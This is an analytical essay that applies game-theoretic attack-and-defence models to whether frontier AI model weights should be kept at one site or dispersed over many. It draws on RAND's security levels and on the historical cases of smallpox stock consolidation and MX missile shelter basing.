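# Guarding many sites or few: attack-and-defence models applied to frontier AI weights

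## What is being guarded and what the models ask

Attack-and-defence models describe mathematically a contest over something valuable. A defender works to protect it, an attacker works to take or destroy it, and their efforts together determine the attacker's chance of success. Economists, computer scientists and terrorism researchers have built such models for airports, ports, power grids and computer networks. Much of that work is about whether a defender with a single security budget should spend it all on one strong site or split it among several weaker ones. A site is any place or organisation that holds the asset and that an attacker has to attack separately.

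Consolidation means keeping everything at one site or a few, and dispersal means spreading it over many. The folk argument for consolidation is that there are fewer doors to guard, and for dispersal that not all the eggs are in one basket. Both are sound under the right assumptions, so neither settles the question. Writing the problem as a model makes those assumptions explicit, so one can look for a break-even point, the value of an assumption at which consolidation and dispersal do equally well.

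### Weights, and what it means to lose them

The asset being guarded is the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs made of many connected units. Weights represent the strength of the connections, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, and training adjusts them repeatedly, using examples. The result is a very large file of learned numbers. Anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model.

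The file costs far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

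Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer's model keeps running as before and the developer may not notice the theft. RAND observes that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. The loss can't be undone, because recovering one stolen disk doesn't rule out other copies. By 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its day. The developer loses exclusive control, and with it the commercial lead and any say over what the stolen copy does, because a thief can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

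An attacker who wipes the weights or wrecks the building, unlike a thief, gains no model, but the defender loses the use of one, at least for a time. A spare copy elsewhere can replace a destroyed file, but it doesn't prevent theft and gives a thief a second place to try. If the attacker sabotages the surrounding plant, a spare file is of little use until there are machines to run it on. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a security review that warned of relatively cheap attacks that could disable a datacentre for months, and of attacks that could steal the models inside or spy on them. An attacker might also secretly tamper with a model's development to change how it behaves, so that the defender goes on using a model that now serves somebody else.

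The usual argument for dispersal is that it limits destruction. Military planners spread aircraft over several airfields so that one raid cannot destroy them all. Dispersal does not protect model weights from theft in the same way, because an attacker who breaches any site holding a full copy can steal the whole model.

Weights also differ from an AI company's other secrets in that a defender can choose where to keep them, including whether to use one site or five. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how that go into building models. Those exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, and some are short enough for a listener to pick up at a party, so a defender cannot gather them all in one place, whatever the budget. A weight file is a single digital object that runs to terabytes,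 which makes a copy in transit easier to spot and stop.

### What "many" can mean

People who argue over whether frontier AI should be kept in one place or many often have different things in mind. They might mean five companies that each train a different model, so that a thief who breaks into one company gets one model out of five. They might mean a single company that keeps the same model in five datacentres, so that a thief who breaks into any of them gets that model. Or they might mean ownership by five organisations, each with its own security budget and its own reasons to spend more or less on it, whatever they hold.

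In the mathematical models, *n* is the number of sites, which is not a direct count of any of these. Two companies that keep their weights in the same building, behind the same guards, may be one site for an attacker who physically breaks in, while one company with one model can easily have several sites. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and customers' premises, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. Each setting can add a location. Exploiting an extra copy with weaker protection is also one of the 38 attack methods in RAND's catalogue, and it defeats a defence that is otherwise complete. RAND considers it critical, from the second of its five security levels, to gather all copies into a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this.

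That is advice to consolidate copies of one model. It does not apply to the question of how many companies should train frontier models, because *n* has a different meaning there.

### Five levels of security

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are the common measure of how well a site protects weights. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, and attackers are measured by their people, time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker measures in full.

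| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper limit of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer means and much better access |
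| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the bottom row to the top, while the assurance of protection weakens. A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attacker, but for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can likely thwart most of its attacker's operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a draft standard for datacentres at that level, measured against the same attacker. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed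 Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 on security assessments that still used the scale to rate two leading developers.

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed some thirty specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system would ever much hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels cover only theft, so a site with a high rating may still be an easy target for someone who only wants to cut its power.

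Even so, the scale makes the choice between one site and five concrete. Suppose the same money buys either one site at SL4 or five at SL3 (the prices are invented). Each of the five should withstand a crime syndicate, but none would reliably withstand a foreign intelligence agency, which would then have five places to steal the weights from. So the attacker's strength can settle the choice without a mathematical model, at least when the gap between attacker and defence is that wide. The models are more useful when the two are closely matched.

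### One site, defence 10, attack 5

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which two or more parties make choices and each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The smallest version of the problem has one site. For example, the defender might put in 10 units of effort and the attacker 5. A unit could be a million dollars or a year of a skilled team's work, as long as it is the same for both.

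Those two numbers do not yet produce an outcome. For that a model needs a contest success function, the rule that turns defence and attack effort at a site into a chance that the site falls. In a lottery contest each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If *a* is the attack effort and *d* the defence effort,

chance that the site falls = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

and 5 against 10 gives 5/15, or one in three. Effort buys tickets, and the side with fewer tickets sometimes wins. In an auction contest the larger effort wins for certain, so a defence of 10 is perfectly safe against 5 and useless against 11. Other rules lie in between. Squaring both efforts before taking the shares, for instance, gives 25/125, or one in five. The same site with the same spending thus carries a risk of 33%, 20% or zero, and the rule alone makes the difference. RAND's levels, read literally, resemble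 the auction, since a site holds up to a certain class of attacker and fails above it. The word "likely" pulls them some way back towards the lottery, as does RAND's own reminder that many attempts together have a better chance than any single one.

Why would the attacker choose 5? Let *v_A* stand for what success is worth to the attacker, in the same units as effort. In a lottery contest the attacker can expect a net gain of

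*v_A* × *a* / (*a* + *d*) − *a*

Suppose that *v_A* is 22.5 and the defence *d* is 10. An attack effort of 4 yields an average net gain of 2.43, an effort of 5 yields 2.50 and an effort of 6 yields 2.44. So 5 is the attacker's best response, the choice that does best for one side given what the other side has chosen. In general, the attacker's best response is √(*v_A* × *d*) − *d*. Once the defence reaches *v_A*, the formula gives zero or less, so in this model a strong enough defence makes attacking not worth the effort.

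The defender also has a best response, which is the defence *d* that minimises the expected loss plus the cost of defence, *v_D* × *a* / (*a* + *d*) + *d*, where *v_D* is what keeping the site is worth to the defender. If *v_D* is 45 and the attack is 5, the total is 25.07 for a defence of 9, 25.00 for 10 and 25.06 for 11, so the best response is 10.

In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. With these two values, 10 and 5 form an equilibrium. If both sides halved their efforts, the site would be just as safe and both would save money, but neither can count on the other to do it. If the site were worth only 30 to the defender, 10 would be too much to spend against an attack of 5. The defender would cut back, the attacker would spend a little more, and the two would settle at about 7.3 and 5.5, where the attack succeeds 43% of the time.

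The auction contest has no such resting point. An attacker facing a defence of 10 would go just above it, the defender would go just above that, and so on until going higher would take more than the site was worth to one of them. That side would drop to zero, the other would cut its spending in response, and the escalation would start again. An equilibrium still exists, but in it each side picks its effort at random from a range, so the other cannot plan to exceed it slightly.

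If the defender splits the defence of 10 equally among five sites, each gets 2. An attacker with 5 can use all of it against one site, which under the lottery rule falls with a probability of 5/7, or 71%, compared with 33% for the single strong site. The other four sites are not attacked. Whether the defender is better or worse off depends on whether losing one site means losing everything, a fifth of the total, or nothing as long as another site survives.

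Three areas of research cover versions of this problem with more sites and cleverer attackers. Research on security games, mostly by computer scientists, deals with how to place a few guards over many targets when the attacker can watch the guards before choosing where to strike. The economics of public goods covers sites with different owners, each of whom decides alone how much to spend on safety that they all share. Research on counterterrorism deals with how to divide a government's budget among possible targets when an attacker who finds one well protected may go to another.

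## Whether losing one site loses everything

The damage from losing one of five sites depends on what the other four are worth without it. Suppose the defender's holdings have total value *V*, and *k* of the *n* sites fall. Under weakest-link loss, the defender loses all of *V* if even one site falls. Under best-shot loss, the defender loses *V* only if all *n* sites fall, and nothing otherwise. Under additive loss, the defender loses the value of each site that falls, which totals *V* × *k*/*n* if the sites are equally valuable.

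Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, coined those two terms for public goods whose supply depends on the smallest or the largest contribution instead of the sum. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, apply them to attack and defence. In their model, a weakest-link network survives only if the defender holds every target, and a best-shot network survives if the defender holds at least one. They describe the two as the ends of a spectrum from exposure to redundancy. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, also study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. Kovenock and Roberson point out that several well-known counterterrorism models instead add up the values of the targets that survive. Two models can therefore disagree about dispersal simply because they assume different loss types.

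### Five sites at 5% each

Suppose each of five sites has a 5% chance of falling, independently of the others. The chance that all five stand is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance that at least one falls is 22.6%. The chance that all five fall is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. The average share of sites lost is 5%.

Those three figures are also the defender's expected losses, as fractions of *V*, under weakest-link, best-shot and additive loss. A single site is either lost or kept, so its expected loss equals its own risk, whatever the loss type. It therefore has the same expected loss as these five sites if its risk is 22.6% under weakest-link loss, 5% under additive loss, or 3 in 10 million under best-shot loss. It is hard to imagine a real building as safe as the best-shot case requires.

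Five sites can together be as safe as one site with a 5% risk of falling, but the risk each can carry depends on the type of loss. Under weakest-link loss, each must have a risk of about 1%, so the defender has to make all five about five times as safe as the single site. Under best-shot loss, each can have a risk of 55%, provided that the sites are independent.

Many real systems combine the two types. Kovenock and Roberson let the defender hold several networks, of either type, and lose if any network fails. For example, a region might need both electricity and water, and have three interchangeable plants for each. If every plant has an independent 5% chance of being knocked out, the chance of losing all three plants of one kind is 1 in 8,000, and the chance of losing either service is about 1 in 4,000.

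These calculations assume a fixed risk per site and leave out how the defender splits the budget and which site the attacker targets. The loss type still matters in a model that includes both, because it determines how much the defender stands to lose from a given set of site risks.

### Copies of one model

The loss type depends on the threat as well as the asset. If a company keeps copies of one model in five datacentres, theft is a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one copy. Destruction is a best-shot problem, because the company keeps the model as long as one copy survives. If each copy independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being destroyed, the company has a 22.6% chance of at least one theft and about a 3-in-10-million chance of losing every copy.

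How many copies such a company should keep depends on the cost of a theft, *T*, and the cost of losing the model for good, *D*. A second copy raises the chance of theft from 5% to 9.75% and cuts the chance of total destruction from 5% to 0.25%. Both changes are 4.75 percentage points, so the second copy is worth having only if *D* is larger than *T*. A third copy adds another 4.5 points to the risk of theft but removes only 0.24 points from the risk of destruction, because so little of that risk is left. It is worth having only if *D* is more than 19 times *T*, and a fourth copy only if *D* is more than 361 times *T*.

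The second copy provides nearly all the protection against destruction, while every copy adds almost the same exposure to theft. The exact ratios depend on the two threats being equally likely. If destruction is only a tenth as likely as theft, even the second copy is worth keeping only when *D* is nearly ten times *T*.

A defender could also split one file into five parts and keep each part at a different site. A thief would then need all five parts and a saboteur would need to destroy only one, which is the reverse of storing a full copy at each site. Splitting gives only limited protection against theft, because the parts have to come together on connected machines whenever the model runs, and a thief can attack the model there.

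### Assets that partly replace one another

Most collections of valuable things are neither exact copies nor wholly separate. A simple rule covers the cases in between. Let the loss of *k* sites out of *n* cost

*V* × (*k*/*n*)^*g*

where the exponent *g* describes how quickly the damage builds up, and the loss is zero if no site falls. When *g* is 1, the rule is additive. When *g* is close to 0, the first site to fall takes nearly everything with it: at *g* = 0.1, losing one site of five costs 85% of the total. When *g* is large, the early losses are cheap and the last one is ruinous: at *g* = 10, losing four sites of five costs only 11%.

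| *g* | Cost of losing one site of five | Expected loss with five independent sites at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest-link) | 100% of *V* | 22.6% of *V* |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10.6% |
| 1 (additive) | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.2% |
| Very large (best-shot) | Almost nothing | 3 in 10 million |

A single site with the same 5% risk has an expected loss of 5% in every row, so the break-even point with equal risk per site is *g* = 1. The defender does better with one site when *g* is below 1 and with five when it is above 1.

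The exponent is illustrative, not measured, though the idea of softened types is old in economics. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, for which the smallest or the largest contribution counts most but the others still count. The rule assumes that all sites are equally valuable, and it cannot describe a threshold, such as when a defender needs exactly three of five sites and has no use for a fourth.

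When assets are interchangeable, the exponent *g* differs between theft and destruction. Suppose five companies have trained models of nearly equal ability. A thief who has stolen one has little reason to steal a second, so for theft *g* is close to 0. If a saboteur wrecks one company's model, its customers can move to the other four, so for destruction *g* is large. The gap between the two exponents grows as the models become more alike. If the five models did entirely different jobs, both exponents would be near 1, and the choice between one site and five would hardly depend on whether the threat was theft or destruction.

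### When the sites share a weakness

The analysis so far has relied heavily on the assumption that sites fall independently. But five datacentres that run the same software have the same flaws, and one administrator may hold the keys to all of them. In the extreme case, a single weakness exposes all five sites, so they act as one site with a 5% chance of falling. The chance that at least one falls, the chance that all fall and the expected share lost are then all 5%, so the three loss types give the same answer.

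It is more realistic to assume that the sites share some flaws but not all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the attacker finds a flaw that opens all five sites, and that otherwise each site falls independently with a probability of 4.04%, which keeps the risk per site at 5%.

| How the five sites are related | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that all five fall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22.6% | 3 in 10 million |
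| One shared flaw, with a 1% chance of use | 19.4% | 1% |
| Every weakness shared | 5% | 5% |

A shared weakness thus lowers the chance of any theft but has a much larger effect on the chance of total destruction, which it raises. The 1% flaw lowers the risk of theft by about a seventh and multiplies the risk of total destruction by 32,000. An estimate of the safety of backups that multiplies small probabilities together is therefore suspect, because even a tiny chance of a common failure far outweighs the other risks. An estimate of the theft risk from many copies is much less sensitive to a shared weakness.

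This also means that following the advice to use a different design at each site can help a thief who needs only one copy. Five different designs protect well against losing every copy, but they create five separate chances of a mistake, where a common design would create one.

The fall in the chance of theft depends on the table comparing sites with the same total risk. If the defender instead adds the shared flaw to sites that already have a 5% risk of their own, the chance of at least one theft rises to 23.4%. A common design lowers the risk of theft only if it replaces the sites' separate weaknesses or is better than what each site would have built for itself.

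### How much the spread of outcomes matters

Under additive loss, one site with a 5% chance of being lost has the same expected loss as five sites with a 5% chance each, but the results vary more with one site. With one site, the defender loses nothing 95% of the time and everything 5% of the time. With five independent sites, the defender loses nothing 77% of the time, a fifth of the total about 20% of the time, and more than a fifth about 2% of the time. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, is about 22% of the total value for one site and 10% for five.

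An insurer covering thousands of unrelated sites can ignore this difference because its good and bad results average out. A defender with a single collection can't, because it can lose that collection only once. If a company would go bankrupt after losing more than half of its assets, its chance of bankruptcy is 5% with one site and about 1 in 860 with five, so it should disperse its assets even though the average loss is the same.

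Some defenders have the opposite interest. A security chief who will lose the job after any breach, however small, has a 95% chance of keeping it with one site and a 77% chance with five. They might consolidate sites to protect their job, even if doing so doesn't help the owner.

In the formula, aversion to large losses has the same effect as a higher exponent. A defender who minds losses in proportion to their square gets the *g* = 2 row of the table, where five sites score 1.2% and one scores 5%. The exponent for the assets depends on how well one asset can stand in for another, while aversion to risk depends on who owns them, so a government and a company can agree on every probability and still disagree about the same five sites. Shared weaknesses also reduce the benefit of using several sites. With the 1% flaw, the standard deviation of the loss for five sites rises from 10% to 13% of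 the total, and when the sites share every weakness it is 22%, the same as for one site.

### Smallpox: down to two laboratories

Two decisions from the Cold War come close to the pure types, because in each one threat mattered far more than the other. The smallpox virus is the weakest-link case. By the late 1970s vaccination had wiped out the disease, which according to the World Health Organization (WHO) killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. But laboratories in several countries still kept the virus, and an escape from any one of them could have brought the disease back. A laboratory worker in London had already caught smallpox by accident in 1973.

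Governments chose to keep the smallpox virus at fewer sites. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group, WHO asked its member states in 1976 to identify the laboratories that held the virus. In 1978 the World Health Assembly, in which those states vote, asked every laboratory outside WHO's collaborating centres to destroy its stocks or hand them over. The National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) dates the decline in the number of laboratories from 1977, and by the end of 1983 all known stocks were in two centres. The two repositories today are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the United States and VECTOR, a state research centre in Russia. WHO manages inspections of both.

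The weakest-link model, in which losing one site loses everything, fits laboratory escapes well. If each laboratory had a 1% risk of an escape each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one escape in a year would be about 40% with 50 laboratories and 2% with two.

Governments worried much less about the stocks being destroyed. In 1996 they decided to destroy the remaining virus themselves in June 1999, though they have since kept it for research. The National Academies record some concern about losing experimental material and genetic information, so *D* was not zero. But it was surely far smaller than *T*, so the reasoning about second copies favours one repository or none. There are two probably more because of Cold War politics than for backup, since neither superpower was likely to leave the only stock with the other.

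The weak point in this success was an incorrect count of the sites. A WHO (2014) committee reported that forgotten vials in the United States contained viable virus. A later search of all American government laboratories found no more. Still, for some three decades there had been more than two sites, and the extra one had no special protection because nobody knew it was there. Under weakest-link loss, a forgotten copy is the worst kind of site, and no amount of spending on the known sites makes it safer.

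### MX: 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

American planners in the 1970s had the opposite problem. The country's land-based nuclear missiles stood in fixed underground silos, and Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to hit them. To deter an attack, the United States needed only enough surviving missiles to retaliate. This is a best-shot problem with a threshold, and it favours dispersal.

In September 1979, President Carter announced a "shell game" for a new missile, the MX (Medalia, *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program*, 1981). The Air Force would move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western desert, one missile to each cluster of 23 shelters, so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters held missiles. According to *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a review by GAO, the auditors of Congress, the aim was to make the attacker use up more warheads than it could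 expect to destroy. Each MX carried ten warheads. To be sure of destroying those ten, the Soviet Union would have had to fire at least 23, one for each shelter in the cluster. One or two accurate warheads might have been enough to destroy a missile in a known silo.

The plan added shelters while keeping the number of missiles at 200. This was cheaper than building thousands of missiles, but it gave all the shelters the same weakness. If Soviet intelligence had found any reliable way to tell a full shelter from an empty one, the Soviet Union would have needed only a few hundred warheads to destroy the missiles, rather than 4,600. The Air Force therefore planned to put simulators, dummy loads that resembled a missile on its launcher, in the empty shelters. In early 1981, GAO still listed the differences between real and dummy loads among the problems that could force changes to the transporter's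 design.

The number of shelters also depended on the number of Soviet warheads. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, priced an earlier version with 5,500 shelters and 310 missiles. After an attack with 5,928 Soviet warheads, this system and the older missiles kept in silos would together have 1,000 warheads left, the number the study assumed for retaliation. The system would cost about $35 billion in 1980 prices. Preserving only 500 warheads would still cost $31 billion, and preserving 2,000 would cost $41 billion. But if the Soviet Union built up to 23,000 smaller warheads, preserving 1,000 would cost $63 billion.

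Soule and Davison estimated that doubling the shelters to 11,000 would offset 4,500 extra Soviet warheads and cost as much as $14 billion, which works out to about $3.1 million for each extra warhead. If the Soviet Union could add a warhead for less than that, including its share of the missile's cost, the race would favour the attacker. According to GAO, the Defense Department assumed that shelters would cost the United States no more than warheads would cost the Soviet Union. GAO noted that the department had not examined whether it could find land for up to 4,600 more shelters, or build 2,000 a year instead of the planned 1,150.

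Reagan (1981) took the other side of that argument when he cancelled the shelters that October. He said the Soviet Union could add missiles faster and just as cheaply, however many shelters the United States built. He denied reporters' suggestions that he was bowing to opposition in Utah and Nevada, where the shelters would have gone. Local politics may still have played a part, so the cancellation is only weak evidence that the calculations went against dispersal.

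He also didn't choose consolidation on its merits. The new missiles were to go into strengthened silos for the time being, and Medalia reports that critics objected that every silo would hold a missile, leaving no decoys to draw fire. The loss type explains why planners wanted thousands of sites, but whether they could afford them depended on what it cost the attacker to add one more warhead.

The administration's longer-term answer was to study several different ways of basing the missile: on aircraft in constant flight, deep underground, or behind a defence that would shoot down incoming warheads. *The MX Basing Debate* (Medalia, 1981) sets out the case for combining such systems, which is that they don't share the same weaknesses. Each has strengths that make up for the failings of another, and an attacker has to spread its effort over all of them. Critics answered that developing so many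 alternatives could leave too little money to deploy any. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) had found five feasible ways to base the missile, each with serious risks, high costs, important uncertainties or other significant drawbacks. In the end the United States deployed 50 MX missiles, all in existing silos.

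## How the number of targets changes an attack-and-defence contest

The Soviet Union could have answered more MX shelters with more warheads, so the danger to each shelter depended partly on the number of shelters. A fixed risk of 5% per site leaves out such reactions. A defender who opens a second site may guard each site less heavily than when there was only one, and the attacker may try harder because there are two ways in. A contest model derives the risk per site from both reactions instead of assuming it.

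### Payoffs and timing

The standard version has one defender, one attacker and *n* identical sites. Both sides decide at the same time how much effort to put into each site, so neither can react to the other's choice. Kovenock and Roberson think this assumption suits computer networks, transport systems and borders, where a defender can hide its defences or move them at random faster than an attacker can follow. Each side pays for all its effort, whether or not it succeeds. For example, the defender still pays its guards on nights when nobody attacks.

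Losses are weakest-link, and the two sides' prizes are again *v_D* and *v_A*. Each side's payoff is what it can expect to win, less what it spends:

defender's payoff = *v_D* × (chance that every site holds) − total defence effort

attacker's payoff = *v_A* × (chance that at least one site falls) − total attack effort

The attacker gains nothing by capturing a second site. The two prizes don't depend on the number of sites, *n*, so any change in the results comes from *n* alone. With one site, this is the contest in which the defence was 10 and the attack was 5.

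### The lottery contest

Clark and Konrad solved this game for the lottery rule, with a separate draw at each site. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the solution and proved that the game has no other equilibrium. As long as the defender's prize is large enough, both sides spread their effort evenly over the sites, in proportion to their prizes. A defender whose prize is five times the attacker's outspends it five to one, and each site holds with probability

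*s* = *v_D* / (*v_A* + *v_D*)

For *v_D* = 200 and *v_A* = 40 this is 5/6. The formula does not include the number of sites. When the defender goes from one site to four, it cuts its effort per site from 27.8 to 16.1, the attacker cuts its own from 5.6 to 3.2, and the risk to each site stays at one in six. The earlier examples' assumption of a fixed risk per site therefore holds in this model, and each new site gives the attacker another one-in-six chance.

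The defence effort at each site is *v_A* × *s*^(*n*+1). Subtracting it for all *n* sites leaves the defender with a payoff of

*v_D* × *s*^*n* × (1 − *n* × (1 − *s*))

The last factor is one minus the sum of the site risks because, at the defender's best response, the effort at each site equals *v_D* times the chance that every site holds times that site's own risk. The defender therefore gains only if the site risks add up to less than 100%. With a risk of one in six per site, it gains from defending five sites and breaks even at six.

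Clark and Konrad's threshold, *v_D* = (*n* − 1) × *v_A*, is the same condition in another form. When *v_D* is below this threshold, the defender guards every site with probability *v_D* / ((*n* − 1) × *v_A*) and otherwise gives up and guards none. With eleven sites in the example, it gives up half the time. Guarding only some of the sites would be pointless, because the attacker needs to breach only one. Always giving up is not an equilibrium either, because the attacker would then cut its effort to almost nothing, and defending would again take little effort. Below the threshold, the defender's average payoff is zero no matter how many more sites it adds.

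Clark and Konrad found that the defender's payoff falls to zero once there are enough sites, even if the defence has an advantage at each one. The advantage only raises the limit, which would go from six sites to eleven if every unit of defence in the example counted double.

The attacker attacks every site even though it needs only one, because effort has diminishing returns under the lottery rule. The first unit at a site adds more to the chance of success than the second. In the earlier case of a defence of 10 split over five sites, an attacker who put all 5 units into one site had a 71% chance of getting in. If it puts 1 unit into each site instead, every site has a one-in-three chance of falling, and because the draws are independent, the chance that at least one falls is 87%.

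### The auction contest

Under the auction rule, both sides choose their efforts at random, whether there is one site or several. Kovenock and Roberson found that this contest has several equilibria, all with the same payoffs. In one, the defender draws a number between zero and *v_A*, with every value equally likely, and puts that much effort into every site. The attacker does not attack with probability 1 − *n* × *v_A* / *v_D*. Otherwise it attacks one site, picked at random, with an effort also drawn between zero and *v_A*.

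The attacker never strikes two sites at once. The defence is equally strong everywhere, so an attack of 20 that fails at one site would have failed at all of them, and a second attack of the same size or smaller would use more resources without raising the chance of success. Kovenock and Roberson call this guerrilla warfare. They derive it from the attacker's own interests, and criticise much of the earlier research for simply assuming a fixed number of attacks, usually one.

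The defender's average payoff is

*v_D* − *n* × *v_A*

or zero if that is negative. The formula has a simple reading. No sensible attacker spends more than *v_A*, so a defender could buy complete safety by putting *v_A* into every site, at a total cost of *n* × *v_A*. The random defence is no cheaper once the losses are included. With four sites and the same prizes as before, complete safety would cost 160. The random defence costs 80 on average, but leaves a 40% chance of losing 200, which is worth another 80.

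If *n* × *v_A* is larger than *v_D*, the attacker always strikes, and the defender leaves every site unguarded with probability 1 − *v_D* / (*n* × *v_A*). In the example, the payoff reaches zero at five sites, one fewer than in the lottery.

| Sites | Lottery: chance of loss | Lottery: total defence effort | Lottery: defender's payoff | Auction: chance of loss | Auction: average total defence effort | Auction: defender's payoff |
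|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 28 | 139 | 10% | 20 | 160 |
| 2 | 31% | 46 | 93 | 20% | 40 | 120 |
| 4 | 52% | 64 | 32 | 40% | 80 | 40 |
| 6 | 67% | 67 | 0 | 58% | 83 | 0 |

The two rules lead to very different attacks, but going from one site to four cuts the defender's payoff by about three quarters under either rule. The payoff falls partly because a loss becomes more likely and partly because guarding more sites is more expensive.

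Real contests probably lie between the two. In *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, Hausken (2007) raised both sides' efforts to a power *m* before calculating each side's share. The lottery has *m* = 1, and the auction is the limit as *m* grows without bound. He found that as the number of sites *n* grows, the defender's payoff falls and the attacker's rises. When the two sides value success equally and pay the same for each unit of effort, the defender's payoff reaches zero once *m* × *n* reaches 2. An evenly matched defender therefore has a payoff of zero with two sites in a lottery, but if luck matters more and *m* is 0.5, its payoff is still positive with three.

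Hausken's solution is less convincing when luck matters little. In one of his examples, with *m* = 2, two sites and attack effort that costs twice as much per unit as defence, the attacker drops out and the defender keeps the full value with almost no effort. That can't be an equilibrium, since an attacker facing almost no defence would attack again. Kovenock and Roberson's solution avoids this problem by making efforts random.

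### When one surviving site is enough

Under best-shot loss the attacker has to win at every site, and the roles reverse. In Kovenock and Roberson's auction contest, the defender now guards at most one site, which it picks at random and keeps secret. The attacker doesn't know where the defence is, so it has to attack all *n* sites, and the most it can afford at each is *v_A* / *n*. A defender who puts that much into a single site is safe. Its payoff is

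*v_D* − *v_A* / *n*

again with a floor of zero. In the example it rises from 160 with one site to 180 with two and 190 with four. The lottery gives nearly the same result. As Hausken points out, a defender who needs one surviving site is in the same position as an attacker who needs one breach, so Clark and Konrad's solution applies with the roles swapped. It gives the defender 139, 180 and 192 for one, two and four sites.

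In the auction contest, a defender loses 120 by spreading weakest-link assets over four sites instead of keeping them in one, but only 30 by keeping best-shot assets in one site instead of spreading them over four. The second loss is smaller because the defender's prize is five times the attacker's, so it is already fairly safe with one site. A defender who is unsure which type of loss it faces therefore has some reason to consolidate, if it values the assets much more than the attacker does.

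A weak defender, by contrast, might as well disperse, at least in this contest. Suppose success is worth 40 to the defender and 100 to the attacker. With a single site, the defender's payoff is zero, and under weakest-link loss adding sites can't make it worse. Under best-shot loss, four sites would give the defender a payoff of 15.

Kovenock and Roberson measure the exposure of a defender who needs several networks at once by adding 1 for every weakest-link site and 1/*n* for every best-shot network of *n* sites. The defender's payoff is *v_D* minus the product of *v_A* and its exposure. The region that needs both electricity and water has an exposure of 2 and a payoff of 120 if it has one plant for each. With three plants for each, its exposure falls to two thirds and its payoff rises to 173.

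The same arithmetic applies to copies of one model. Theft is weakest-link, because the thief needs only one copy, and destruction is best-shot, because the saboteur must destroy them all. In the auction model, *n* copies cost the defender *n* times the thief's prize plus the saboteur's prize divided by *n*. This assumes that the thief and the saboteur are different attackers, that each threat needs its own defence, and that the defender values the model enough to stay in both contests. A second copy is worth having if the saboteur's prize is more than twice the thief's, a third if it is more than six times as large, and a fourth if it is more than twelve times as large.

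When every copy had a fixed 5% risk from each threat, the corresponding ratios were 1, 19 and 361. Those ratios compared the defender's losses, while the ones here compare the attackers' prizes, so the two sets are not directly interchangeable. But third and fourth copies look much less wasteful once the attacker can react, because a saboteur who has to win at four sites is less likely to try, and the defender also spends less on guards.

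### A neutral benchmark

Since more sites hurt the defender under weakest-link loss and help it under best-shot loss, there should be a case in between where the number makes no difference. The following calculation is not taken from any of these papers, but it needs only the lottery payoff for a single site, which is

*v_D*³ / (*v_A* + *v_D*)²

If the asset is divided into *n* equal parts, each part is worth *v_D* / *n* to the defender and *v_A* / *n* to the attacker, and the two sides fight a separate contest over each. The numerator of the defender's payoff shrinks by a factor of *n*³ and the denominator by *n*², so each contest yields exactly 1/*n* of the single contest's payoff, and the total is unchanged. With four sites, each is worth 50 to the defender and 10 to the attacker. The defender's payoff is 34.7 per contest and 139 in total, the same as for a single site.

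The result is the same in the auction contest, since *n* × (*v_D* / *n* − *v_A* / *n*) equals *v_D* − *v_A*. Total spending and the average share lost don't change either.

The loss here is additive, and the number of sites has no effect of its own on the defender's average payoff, as in the fixed-risk calculation for *g* = 1. Four sites did so much worse than one in the table because losing any of them meant losing everything. The argument that one site is safer because it gives an attacker fewer targets therefore depends on the loss being closer to weakest-link than to additive. The argument that a single site is too tempting a target also fails if the loss is additive, because the larger prize justifies a proportionally larger defence.

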